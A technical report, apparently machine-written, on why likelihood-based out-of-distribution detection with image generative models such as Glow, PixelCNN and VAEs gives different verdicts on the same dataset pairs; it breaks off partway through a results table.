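# Why out-of-distribution detection gives different verdicts on the same pair of image datasets under different generative models

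## Generative models and the tests built on their likelihoods

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning system's training data. Such inputs are called out-of-distribution, or foreign for short, while inputs from the training source are called in-distribution. Detection is useful because a neural network returns an answer for any input. For example, a classifier trained only on handwritten digits will label a picture of a shoe as a digit, possibly with high confidence. A detector could reject the picture before it reaches the classifier.

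A generative model, which learns the probability distribution of its training data, can serve as an out-of-distribution detector. Many generative models can compute an image's likelihood, which is its probability or probability density under the learned distribution. A low likelihood should indicate that the image is foreign, meaning that it comes from outside that distribution. In practice, for the same pair of training and foreign datasets, a likelihood test can detect nearly every batch of foreign images under one type of generative model and almost none under another.

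### Low density as a warning sign

The idea is older than deep learning. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, started from an industrial complaint that nobody could easily show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. Bishop identified novel inputs as an important potential source of errors, proposed a way to measure novelty, and tried it on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the "normal" states of a system, set a threshold for novelty, and used the result to find epileptic seizures in a medical recording.

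A classifier is trustworthy in regions where its training set contained many examples. A density model fitted to the same training set should assign high density to those regions and low density elsewhere, so a low density is a reason to withhold the classifier's answer. By the late 2010s, deep networks could fit densities to images with thousands of pixel values, and this old proposal looked ready to use on a larger scale.

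### Likelihood and bits per dimension

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel. The probability of any one such list is minute, so researchers work with its logarithm, and they divide by the number of values D to get a figure of manageable size:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

A lower score means that the model assigns the images a higher probability. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) describes the score as the number of bits that a compression scheme based on the model would need for each colour value, apart from a small overhead. *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016) lists scores for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. A uniform distribution, under which all 256 values are equally likely, scores 8.00, a single multivariate Gaussian 4.70, and the best neural network of the time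 3.00. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reported lossless compression of the same dataset at 2.37.

Dividing by the image's 3,072 dimensions makes differences in log-likelihood look smaller than they are. A difference of 0.1 bits per dimension is about 307 bits over the whole image, so one likelihood is about 2^307 times the other.

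Some models treat pixel values as continuous and return a density instead of a probability. Because real pixel values are whole numbers, a flexible enough model can raise its likelihood without limit, even on test images, by placing ever taller and narrower spikes of density on the whole numbers, while learning nothing about pictures. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) sets out the remedy, which is to add random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. It also shows that summing the model's density over all noisy versions of an image gives a proper probability for the original image. The average log-density of the noisy versions can never exceed the logarithm of that probability.

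So a continuous model's score is on the same scale as a discrete model's, but it tends to be too low. This reconciles *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, which called the two kinds of score directly comparable, with *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021), which objected that the comparison puts continuous models at a disadvantage. Adding noise is still standard practice, according to *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025), although in diffusion models it leaves a mismatch between the Gaussian noise around each image in training and the uniform noise used in evaluation. The one-sided test and the typicality test, both described below, avoid most of these problems because each compares images under a single model.

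A model with a good likelihood can also produce bad images. Theis and colleagues considered a mixture that draws from an excellent model 1% of the time and from white noise the other 99%. Nearly all its samples are noise, yet its log-likelihood is at most log 100 lower than the excellent model's. That is about 4.6 in natural-log units, or 0.002 bits per dimension for an image with 3,072 values. If memorised training images replace the white noise, nearly all the samples look real, and the likelihood again barely changes. How a model's samples look is therefore poor evidence of how the model will rank images.

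### Four routes to a likelihood

Autoregressive models predict an image one value at a time. PixelCNN, the model of this type in the OOD studies, runs through the image row by row and pixel by pixel, and writes the probability of the whole as a product:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Within a pixel, green depends on red, and blue depends on both. One convolutional network computes all the factors, with masks on its filters that block information from below or to the right of the current pixel. For each colour value, the network assigns a probability to each of the 256 possible levels. The product of the factors is therefore an exact probability and needs no added noise. Each factor measures how well the pixels above and to the left predict the next value, so the product measures how predictable the image is locally. Gated PixelCNN, an improved version by van den Oord and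 colleagues, reached 3.03 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10.

Normalizing flows take a different path. A flow converts an image x into a vector z of the same length through a chain of invertible steps, and training shapes the steps so that the vectors fit a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The likelihood follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

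The first term is the log-density of the vector under the Gaussian. The second, the volume term, measures how much the map stretches space around x, and more stretching raises the likelihood. For example, if z = 2x in one dimension, a short interval of x maps to an interval of z twice as long, so the density at x is twice the density at z.

The flow in most of the experiments below is Glow (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018), which is built from repeated blocks of three operations: a rescaling of each channel, an invertible matrix that mixes the channels, and a coupling layer. The coupling layer, which does most of the modelling, splits its input in half and leaves one half unchanged. A neural network uses that half to compute a scale and a shift for the other. Because its input is unchanged, the network can recompute the scale and shift, which makes the layer exactly invertible. The layer's contribution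 to the volume term is the sum of the logarithms of the scales. Glow can therefore compute the density exactly. It scored 3.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, which was strong for a flow in 2018 but is weak for any model now.

Variational autoencoders (VAEs), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, only get part of the way. A VAE supposes that every image arises from a hidden code z: the code comes from a simple prior distribution p(z), and a network called the decoder turns it into a distribution over images p(x | z). The likelihood of an image is then an average over all possible codes, an integral that nobody can compute for a neural decoder. Kingma and Welling added a second network, the encoder, whose output q(z | x) is a guess at which codes could have produced the image. With it they derived a lower bound:

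log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation is over codes drawn from the encoder, and it rewards codes from which the decoder can rebuild the image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and here penalises codes that stray from the prior. The bound is lower than the true log-likelihood by exactly the divergence between the encoder's distribution over codes and the correct one. This gap can vary between images. Training shrinks it on training images, but it may remain larger on foreign ones, so a VAE may give a foreign image a low score because the image is improbable or because the encoder approximates the correct distribution over its codes poorly.

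Diffusion models have the longest chain of steps, often a thousand. A fixed process adds a little noise to the image at each step until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse the process. The likelihood again cannot be computed directly, but a bound on the negative log-likelihood splits into one term per step. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) reported that on CIFAR-10 the final step, from a barely noisy image back to the clean one, contributed 1.97 bits per dimension, and all the earlier steps together contributed 1.78. More than half of the total therefore describes detail too fine for the eye to see.

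Computing the full bound is slow. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024), Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues needed about a minute per image for a thousand-step model, so they used only the final-step term, log p(x₀ | x₁), where x₀ is the clean image and x₁ is the same image after one step of noise. They acknowledged that this number is very different from the full log-likelihood. Judging by the 2020 figures, it is also the part of the bound that measures detail too fine to see. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) introduced a third option, which replaces the random backward process with a deterministic one and yields an exact likelihood through a continuous version of the change of variables in flows. One trained diffusion model can therefore supply several different "likelihoods", and a result about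 diffusion models is hard to interpret without knowing which one the experiment used.

The rest of this report does not cover generative adversarial networks, the other well-known family of image generators, because their likelihoods are hard even to approximate.

### The datasets

The experiments draw on a small stock of public image collections. The grey ones have 784 values per image and the coloured ones 3,072.

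| Dataset | Content | Format in these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | Items of clothing, shoes and bags | 28 × 28, grey |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28 × 28, grey |
| NotMNIST | Letters A to J in many typefaces | 28 × 28, grey |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle | 32 × 32, colour |
| SVHN | House numbers cropped from street photographs | 32 × 32, colour |
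| CelebA | Faces of celebrities | 32 × 32, colour |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 32 × 32, colour |
| ImageNet32 | Photographs of a thousand kinds of object, scaled down | 32 × 32, colour |

A dataset pair consists of a training dataset and a second dataset that stands in for out-of-distribution data. "CIFAR-10 against SVHN" means that the model is trained on CIFAR-10 and the test should flag images from SVHN. This convention is convenient because the right answer is known in advance, but some pairs make more sense than others. SVHN's house numbers are plainly different from CIFAR-10's photographs of frogs and lorries. Dauncey and colleagues saw no meaningful boundary between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet32, and they questioned why anyone should expect a detector to find one.

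### The 2018 result

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), by Eric Nalisnick and four co-authors, showed in a direct test that generative models do not always assign low likelihoods to images from outside their training source. They trained a Glow model, somewhat reduced to fit on one graphics processor, and measured its average bits per dimension on images from its training source and from other sources.

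| Glow trained on | Training images | New images, same source | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

In both cases the model assigns a higher probability to the foreign images than to the training images, by about one bit per dimension. The difference between 3.46 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 2.39 for SVHN is about 3,300 bits per image. The histograms show the whole SVHN distribution shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few odd images do not explain the difference. A Glow trained on CelebA also assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to its training data, and a Glow trained on ImageNet did so for both SVHN and CIFAR-10, though the difference for CIFAR-10 was modest. PixelCNN and a VAE reproduced the effect on both pairs in the table. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow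 models left the effect nearly unchanged.

The effect runs in only one direction, since a Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 the lower likelihood, as expected. Under the CIFAR-10 model, images of a single constant colour get the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Training has some effect, since a Glow trained on SVHN scores 2.057 on new SVHN images, better than the CIFAR-10 model's 2.389. But the scores depend less on the training set than on which of the two kinds of image is being scored. Dauncey and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 with Glow and, for the first time, with a diffusion model. They also found that the test datasets kept much the same order from most to least likely, whatever the models had trained on.

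### The one-sided test and the typicality test

The one-sided likelihood test is the oldest way to turn a likelihood into a verdict. It scores an image x as S(x) = −log p(x) and flags the image as out-of-distribution when the score exceeds a threshold. One normally sets the threshold so that the test accepts nearly all in-distribution images. When CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution dataset and SVHN is the out-of-distribution one, any such threshold lies well above 3.46 bits per dimension. SVHN images average 2.39, so they fall below the threshold and the test does not flag them.

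Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed flagging likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. They had noticed that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates images that look like house numbers, even though it gives such images high likelihood. They took this as a sign that the model's samples come from its typical set, where the negative log-probability is close to its average, rather than from the regions of highest density. Their typicality test works on a batch of M images at a time, where M can be 1.

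1. Compute the average negative log-likelihood over the training set. Call it Ĥ.
2. From a validation set of images that the model did not train on, draw K batches of M images each, at random and with replacement.
3. For every one of these batches, compute the average negative log-likelihood and take its absolute distance from Ĥ.
4. Set the threshold at the 0.99 quantile of those K distances, the value that 99% of them do not exceed.
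5. For a new batch, compute the same distance from Ĥ. If it is larger than the threshold, flag the batch as OOD.

Everything up to the fourth step happens once, before any test data arrive. In the experiments, the validation set held 5,000 images and K was 50, so the 0.99 quantile is at or close to the largest of the fifty distances. Using more batches reportedly made no marked difference. A model usually does slightly worse on new images than on its training images (3.464 against 3.386 in the CIFAR-10 case). Setting the threshold with held-out images allows for this difference, which would otherwise cause false alarms on ordinary new data.

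The first step measures distance from the average negative log-likelihood of the training images, whereas the theory of typical sets calls for the model's entropy, which is the average over images the model itself generates. Nalisnick and colleagues tried using generated images and found that this generally worked worse. For FashionMNIST against NotMNIST under Glow, the version based on training images flagged 69% of the batches of 10 and 100% of the batches of 25, while the version based on generated images flagged none of either size. They attributed the failure to the wide scatter of likelihoods among the generated images. The training average matches the model's entropy only if the model has fitted the data well.

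The test's verdict depends heavily on batch size. Suppose that single CIFAR-10 images scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 0.6 bits per dimension. The threshold for single images is then about 1.5. SVHN's average lies 1.0 away from Ĥ, so a typical SVHN image passes. For averages over ten images, the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √10, the threshold drops to about 0.5, and a batch of ten SVHN images fails. The measured results follow this pattern. Under the Glow model of Nalisnick and colleagues, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches at M = 2 and all of them at M = 10, with about 1% false alarms on CIFAR-10.

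Large batches help only when all the images in a batch come from the same source, which isn't guaranteed when a system receives its inputs one by one. And if the out-of-distribution images have the same average log-likelihood as the training images, increasing the batch size will not help detect them.

### AUROC and batch rejection rate

Studies report how well a test works in two main ways, which are easy to confuse. One is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the test scores a random out-of-distribution image as more anomalous than a random in-distribution image. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means the test ranks such pairs in the wrong order more often than not.

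The choice of test can change the AUROC even when the model and images stay the same. For example, a model might assign 3.1, 3.5 and 3.8 bits per dimension to three in-distribution images and 2.2, 2.5 and 3.6 to three foreign ones, with a training average of 3.4. There are nine ways to pair a foreign image with an in-distribution one, and the AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the foreign image has the higher, more suspicious score. The one-sided test uses bits per dimension as the score, so the foreign image scores higher in only two pairs (3.6 against 3.1 and 3.6 against 3.5), and the AUROC is 2/9, or 0.22. The typicality test uses the distance from 3.4, which is 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 for the in-distribution images and 1.2, 0.9 and 0.2 for the foreign ones. The foreign image now scores higher in seven pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78.

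The batch rejection rate is the share of batches of M images that a test flags at a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and M = 1, the typicality test in the example flags none of the in-distribution images and two of the three foreign images, a rate of 0.67. In a real experiment, 5,000 foreign images make 200 batches of 25, and if the test flags 148, the rate is 0.74. The rate on in-distribution batches is the false-alarm rate, or type-I error rate, and should be close to zero.

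A rejection rate depends on the chosen threshold, while an AUROC does not, so the two can give different impressions of how well a test works. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN under Glow, Dauncey and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.86 for the typicality test on single images, which suggests a fairly good detector. Nalisnick and colleagues measured a rejection rate of 42% on the same pair, using batches of two and a threshold that lets 99% of in-distribution batches through, which suggests a poor one. The two groups trained different Glow models, so the comparison is rough, but the results need not conflict. Most foreign images can score as less typical than most in-distribution images and still fall short of a strict threshold. A rejection rate of 0.01 on foreign batches is also ambiguous, because it may mean that their likelihoods overlap perfectly with those of the training data or that they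 cluster more tightly around the training average than those of in-distribution batches do. Only the AUROC distinguishes these cases.

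## How two models can disagree about the same pair

Both tests score an image by its negative log-likelihood under a model, so changing the model changes the score even if the datasets and the test stay the same. A short derivation separates the part of the average score that depends only on the data from the part that depends on the model.

### Splitting the average score

Let p be the distribution of the training data, q the distribution of the foreign data, and m the model. The entropy H(p) is the average negative log-probability of data from p under p itself. It measures how unpredictable the data are. The divergence KL(p ‖ m), which already appeared in the VAE's bound, is the average extra cost of scoring data from p with m instead of with p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when m and p are the same distribution. An average score is the sum of the two:

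average score of training data = H(p) + KL(p ‖ m)

average score of foreign data = H(q) + KL(q ‖ m)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the gap:

gap = H(q) − H(p) + KL(q ‖ m) − KL(p ‖ m)

A positive gap means that the foreign data are less likely on average, as the one-sided test requires. The gap is negative for Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, which means that the SVHN images are more likely on average than the CIFAR-10 images.

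*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) applied this decomposition to OOD detection. The identity is standard and holds for any model with a density. For example, *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) derives it for the deterministic likelihood of a diffusion model. In the edge case where m gives zero density to some of the foreign data, KL(q ‖ m) is infinite. This would happen with a perfect model of p whenever p and q do not overlap.

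The pair alone fixes the two entropies, whatever part they play in the reversals on real images. They cancel when two models, m₁ and m₂, score the same pair:

gap₁ − gap₂ = [KL(q ‖ m₁) − KL(q ‖ m₂)] − [KL(p ‖ m₁) − KL(p ‖ m₂)]

If the two models fit the training distribution equally well, the second bracket is zero, and any difference between their gaps comes from the scores they assign to the foreign data.

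The pair does set a lower limit on the average score of the foreign data, which cannot fall below H(q) under any model because a divergence cannot be negative. If H(q) is higher than the average score of the training data, the gap is positive for every model that fits the training data at least that well. If H(q) is lower, the gap can have either sign.

The entropies of real image datasets are unknown, so the four terms can't be measured separately, but scores from other models give bounds. A Glow trained on SVHN scores 2.057 bits per dimension on new SVHN images, so the entropy of SVHN is at most about that. The CIFAR-10 Glow scores 2.389 on the same images, so its KL(q ‖ m) is at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or roughly 1,000 bits per image. Similarly, the cascaded diffusion model of 2025 compressed CIFAR-10 to 2.37 bits per dimension, while the 2018 Glow scored 3.464, so Glow's KL(p ‖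 m) is at least 1.09. That is slightly more than the whole gap between Glow's scores on the two datasets, 1.075.

### What training leaves open

Maximum-likelihood training lowers the average score of the training data, which amounts to lowering KL(p ‖ m) because H(p) is constant. The objective does not include the other divergence, KL(q ‖ m). Kim and Yoon (2026) point out in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* that nobody can control this divergence directly, because q is unavailable during training.

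A variant of the mixture that Theis and colleagues used shows how much room this leaves. Take a model m, mix in 1% of some other model r, and call the result m′:

m′(x) = 0.99 m(x) + 0.01 r(x)

Since m′(x) is at least 0.99 m(x), an image's log-likelihood is at most 0.01 nats lower under m′ than under m. (A nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, about 1.44 bits.) Since m′(x) is also at least 0.01 r(x), the log-likelihood is at most 4.6 nats lower than under r. Now let m be the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and r the Glow trained on SVHN. The mixture would score SVHN at 2.06 bits per dimension or better instead of 2.389, an improvement of about 1,000 bits per image. Each CIFAR-10 image would lose at most 0.01 nats, too little to show on a training curve.

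The same kind of change works in the other direction. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 never seems to generate house numbers, so the region of image space that house numbers occupy presumably holds almost none of the model's probability. Setting the density to zero in that region and rescaling the rest would hardly change the likelihood of any CIFAR-10 image, but it would make KL(q ‖ m) infinite.

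Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, prove a more extreme result. For any bounded density and any finite sets of training and foreign images, there is another density that agrees with the first on every training image and exceeds any chosen level on every foreign one. They keep the original density in tiny balls around the training images and move all the remaining probability into small balls around the foreign images. The new density is useless as a model because, unlike the mixture above, it is zero at nearly every new image from the training source.

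Real flows have this freedom too. Kirichenko and co-authors trained RealNVP, an earlier flow built from coupling layers like Glow's, to raise the likelihood of one dataset while lowering that of another. When they raised the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lowered that of CelebA, the flow separated the two clearly but still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, so constraining the divergence for CelebA did not constrain it for SVHN.

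*Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) points out that many density models are plausible for the same training data, which can't be seen from a single trained model. Retraining may not reveal much of this variety, however, since the average of five Glow models showed nearly the same reversal as one.

### Where the typicality test is blind

As batches grow, the average score of a foreign batch settles at H(q) + KL(q ‖ m). With unlimited training data, the typicality test's reference value Ĥ equals H(p) + KL(p ‖ m), and the threshold shrinks towards zero. A large enough batch will then expose any foreign source, unless

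H(q) + KL(q ‖ m) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ m)

The gap is then exactly zero, which puts the foreign dataset in the test's blind spot. Larger batches do not help, because the spread of the foreign averages and the threshold both shrink by a factor of √M, so the rejection rate does not change. Both sides of the condition depend on the model, so a foreign dataset can be in one model's blind spot and well outside another's. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem had anticipated such a case, noting that the test accounts for the entropy of the training data but not of the incoming data, so quite different entropies and divergences can add up to the same likelihood.

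With finite data, the test misses sources across a range of average scores instead of at a single value. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 scores new CIFAR-10 images 0.078 bits per dimension worse than its training images, so a threshold set on new images cannot drop below that difference, however large the batches. Large batches from any source that averages between about 3.31 and 3.46 bits per dimension will pass.

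Real images can easily be altered so that both the one-sided test and the typicality test fail to detect them. In *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2020) doubled the contrast of SVHN's house-number images. The images were still recognizable as house numbers, but their likelihoods under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 now coincided with those of CIFAR-10, and neither test could tell the two datasets apart. Adjusting the contrast worked for almost all the pairs they tried and required no knowledge of the model's parameters.

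### A constructed example with two variances

A made-up example shows two models disagreeing. It uses only Gaussian distributions, and every term can be calculated. Such a simple example is still relevant to deep models because *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) found that even a single multivariate Gaussian can mimic their failures.

The training data have 1,000 independent coordinates with mean zero, half with variance 1 and half with variance 4. The first model is the true distribution. The second must use one variance for all coordinates, and the best fit is 2.5, the average of 1 and 4. On the training data, the second model scores 111.6 nats worse than the first, or 0.16 bits per dimension.

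For either model, the score of a sample x is a constant plus the sum of xᵢ² / 2vᵢ, where vᵢ is the variance that the model assigns to coordinate i. Suppose that the foreign data have variance 0.5 in the first half of the coordinates and 6 in the second. The true model divides each square by the correct training variance, so the average ratio falls from 1 to 0.5 in the first half and rises from 1 to 1.5 in the second. These changes cancel, so the foreign data have the same average log-likelihood as the training data. The cruder model divides every square by 2.5. Its average ratio falls from 0.4 to 0.2 in the first half but rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in the second, so the changes do not cancel. The average log-likelihood of the foreign data is therefore 150 nats lower than that of the training data, whose scores have a standard deviation of 26 nats.

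In the next example, the foreign data have variances of 1.7 and 1.2. The ratios under the true model are now 1.7 and 0.3, which again average to 1, so their effects on the likelihood cancel. Under the cruder model, the foreign data's log-likelihood is 210 nats higher than the training data's, so the one-sided test passes them all and the typicality test flags them all.

The cruder model is not always the better detector. When the foreign variances are 2 and 3, it fails to distinguish the two datasets, while the true model detects every foreign sample. The table gives all three cases in nats, with the share of single samples that each test flags at a 1% false-alarm rate.

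| Foreign variances | Model | H(q) − H(p) | KL(q ‖ m) | KL(p ‖ m) | Gap | One-sided test flags | Typicality test flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 6 | True | −71.9 | 71.9 | 0 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.5 and 6 | Single variance | −71.9 | 333.5 | 111.6 | 150 | 99% | 99% |
| 1.7 and 1.2 | True | −168.3 | 168.3 | 0 | 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 1.7 and 1.2 | Single variance | −168.3 | 69.9 | 111.6 | −210 | 0% | 100% |
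| 2 and 3 | True | 101.4 | 86.1 | 0 | 187.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 and 3 | Single variance | 101.4 | 10.2 | 111.6 | 0 | under 1% | under 1% |

The 2% and 3% are slightly above the false-alarm rate because the foreign scores vary slightly more than the training scores. Larger batches would not raise these percentages.

Each model has a line of blind spots, where foreign and training data have the same average log-likelihood. If the foreign variances are a and b, the line is a + b/4 = 2 for the true model and a + b = 5 for the cruder one. The two lines cross only at a = 1 and b = 4, which is the training distribution itself. So for foreign data of this kind, the average log-likelihood always differs from that of the training data under at least one of the two models.

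The gap is a sum over coordinates, so it grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. With 10 coordinates instead of 1,000, the gap would fall from 150 nats to 1.5, which is less than the standard deviation of 2.6, so the cruder model would detect very little.

In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) study this effect for a nearly perfect model. For such a model, the gap is negative when H(p) − H(q) exceeds KL(q ‖ p). They prove that when this holds and the coordinates are independent, a lower bound on the gap falls linearly with the number of coordinates. (For the first two foreign datasets in the table, the two quantities are exactly equal.) They also trained RealNVP on images reduced to varying numbers of roughly independent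 components. For CIFAR-100, a companion to CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, against SVHN, the AUROC fell from 0.35 with 30 components to 0.08 with 1,024. For SVHN against CIFAR-100, it rose from 0.86 to 0.99, so adding components strengthened both the wrong verdict and the right one. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN the change was smaller, from 0.31 to 0.23.

Individual samples can depart from the gap in averages, but Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem bound how often they do. If the foreign data are more likely on average by μ, and the variances of the two sets of scores add up to σ², then a random foreign sample is more likely than a random training sample with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². In the case with the gap of −210, σ² is 853 and the bound is 98%, so the one-sided test has an AUROC of at most 0.02.

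### The subset condition

Nalisnick and colleagues describe what their test misses differently. They argue in an appendix that, as batches grow, the test will detect the foreign data unless q's typical set lies inside the model's. This condition is looser than equal averages, and the constructed example shows that it is not quite right.

With foreign variances of 0.5 and 6, a foreign sample's squares might be 20% larger than usual in the first half and 20% smaller in the second. These deviations cancel under q, so the sample belongs to the typical set of q. Under the true model, its score is 50 nats below the average, which is more than two standard deviations, so a reasonably narrow typical set of the model excludes it. The typical set of q is therefore not a subset of the model's, yet the test still fails to detect the foreign data.

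The last step of the proof is flawed. Equal averages imply that nearly all large foreign batches fall within the model's typical set, but not that every member of q's typical set does. Such containment is sufficient, but not necessary, for the test to miss nearly all large foreign batches.

Nalisnick and colleagues reason that a model with higher entropy has a larger typical set and so is more likely to miss foreign data. In the example, the single-variance model has 111.6 nats more entropy than the true model, but it detects two of the three foreign datasets and the true model detects only one. They also report that a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 flags only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch, and they attribute this to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100. But that would put the training set inside the foreign set, while their condition requires the foreign set to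 lie inside the training set. The exact condition requires only that the two datasets have nearly the same average likelihood under that Glow.

### A flow that resembles the single-variance model

The cruder model, the single-variance Gaussian, has a fairly close counterpart among real flows. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* includes a version of Glow whose coupling layers can shift values but not scale them, so the volume term is the same for every image. If both datasets are assumed to have the same mean, a second-order approximation for this constant-volume Glow gives the gap as a weighted sum of differences in pixel variance, one for each colour channel. The Gaussian's gap is likewise a sum of differences in variance, taken over coordinates and divided by twice the model's variance of 2.5.

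The weights are never negative, and SVHN has the lower variance in all three channels (49.6 against 61.9 in the first, for example). The approximation therefore predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN than for CIFAR-10 for any non-degenerate parameter values. The trained constant-volume Glow showed this reversal. The approximation is crude, as its authors acknowledge, but it suggests that an architecture can rule out many of the outcomes that the training objective allows. If it holds, retraining a constant-volume Glow will not change which dataset gets the higher likelihood, so a different verdict has to come from another kind of model.

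## Measured disagreements on the same dataset pairs

The Gaussian example shows that two models can give opposite verdicts on the same pair of datasets. Trained image models also do this, but only on some pairs.

### FashionMNIST against letters and digits

In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues trained a Glow, a PixelCNN and a VAE on FashionMNIST. They then ran the typicality test on batches of new clothing images, of MNIST digits and of NotMNIST letters. The table gives the share of batches that the test flagged.

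| Model | Images per batch | FashionMNIST (false alarms) | MNIST | NotMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 2 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Glow | 10 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Glow | 25 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PixelCNN | 2 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| PixelCNN | 10 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| PixelCNN | 25 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| VAE | 2 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| VAE | 10 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| VAE | 25 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

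With 25 letters in a batch, the test flags every batch under Glow and the VAE, but only 1% of batches under PixelCNN. Under the VAE, batches of two are enough. Under PixelCNN, the rate stays the same as the batches grow, as expected for a dataset in the blind spot. It is also slightly lower than the rate at which the test falsely flags clothing. PixelCNN's likelihood histograms for letters and clothing overlap almost perfectly, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions instead of averages, did no better on the same likelihoods.

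The digits are much easier to detect. All three models give MNIST a higher average likelihood than FashionMNIST, and with ten or more images per batch, the test detects at least 94% of the digit batches under each model. With two images per batch, the detection rates still differ, and PixelCNN has the highest. PixelCNN is therefore the most sensitive of the three to digits, even though it misses the letters entirely, so no single ranking of the models by sensitivity fits both pairs.

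Nalisnick and colleagues repeated every test ten times with different random splits of the test images. The rates varied widely for pairs of images (a standard deviation of 0.13 for PixelCNN on digits), but for NotMNIST in batches of 25 the standard deviation was 0.01 or less under every model. The choice of test images therefore can't explain the disagreement. But the repeats all used the same three trained models, so they don't measure how much the results would change if Glow or PixelCNN were retrained.

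Other flows reverse the order of clothing and digits. Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, tested masked autoregressive flows (MAFs), which rescale and shift each pixel value by amounts that depend on all the earlier values. MAFs compute these amounts with fully connected networks, whereas Glow uses convolutions. Just and Ghosal also tested a more flexible related model, the block neural autoregressive flow (BNAF), and a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix. They trained all of these models on FashionMNIST.

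| Model | Average log-likelihood, new FashionMNIST | Average log-likelihood, MNIST | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 294 | −31 | 0.87 |
| Small MAF | 613 | −517 | 0.92 |
| Large MAF | 1,749 | 1,267 | 0.74 |
| BNAF | 1,906 | 1,943 | 0.50 |

The one-sided test fails on this pair under all three models in the first table (Glow, PixelCNN and the VAE), but it works fairly well under the small MAF. A better fit to the training data didn't improve detection. The large MAF gives clothing a much higher likelihood than the small MAF does, yet the test is worse at detecting digits with it. BNAF fits best of all, and the test can't separate the two datasets with it.

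### Six colour pairs under four models

*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* tests colour images one at a time. It compares PixelCNN++ (an improved PixelCNN) with two VAEs, with codes of 64 and 512 numbers, and with a Gaussian fitted to the pixel values. For models trained on TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), it replaces PixelCNN++ with PixelSNAIL, a related autoregressive network.

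Each cell below gives the AUROC for the one-sided test, followed by the AUROC for a two-sided test that flags images whose likelihood is far from the in-distribution median. This two-sided test is nearly the same as the typicality test at M = 1. The AUROCs have a sampling error of about 0.01.

| Pair | PixelCNN++ or PixelSNAIL | VAE, 64 | VAE, 512 | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.64 / 0.47 | 0.76 / 0.61 | 0.77 / 0.69 |
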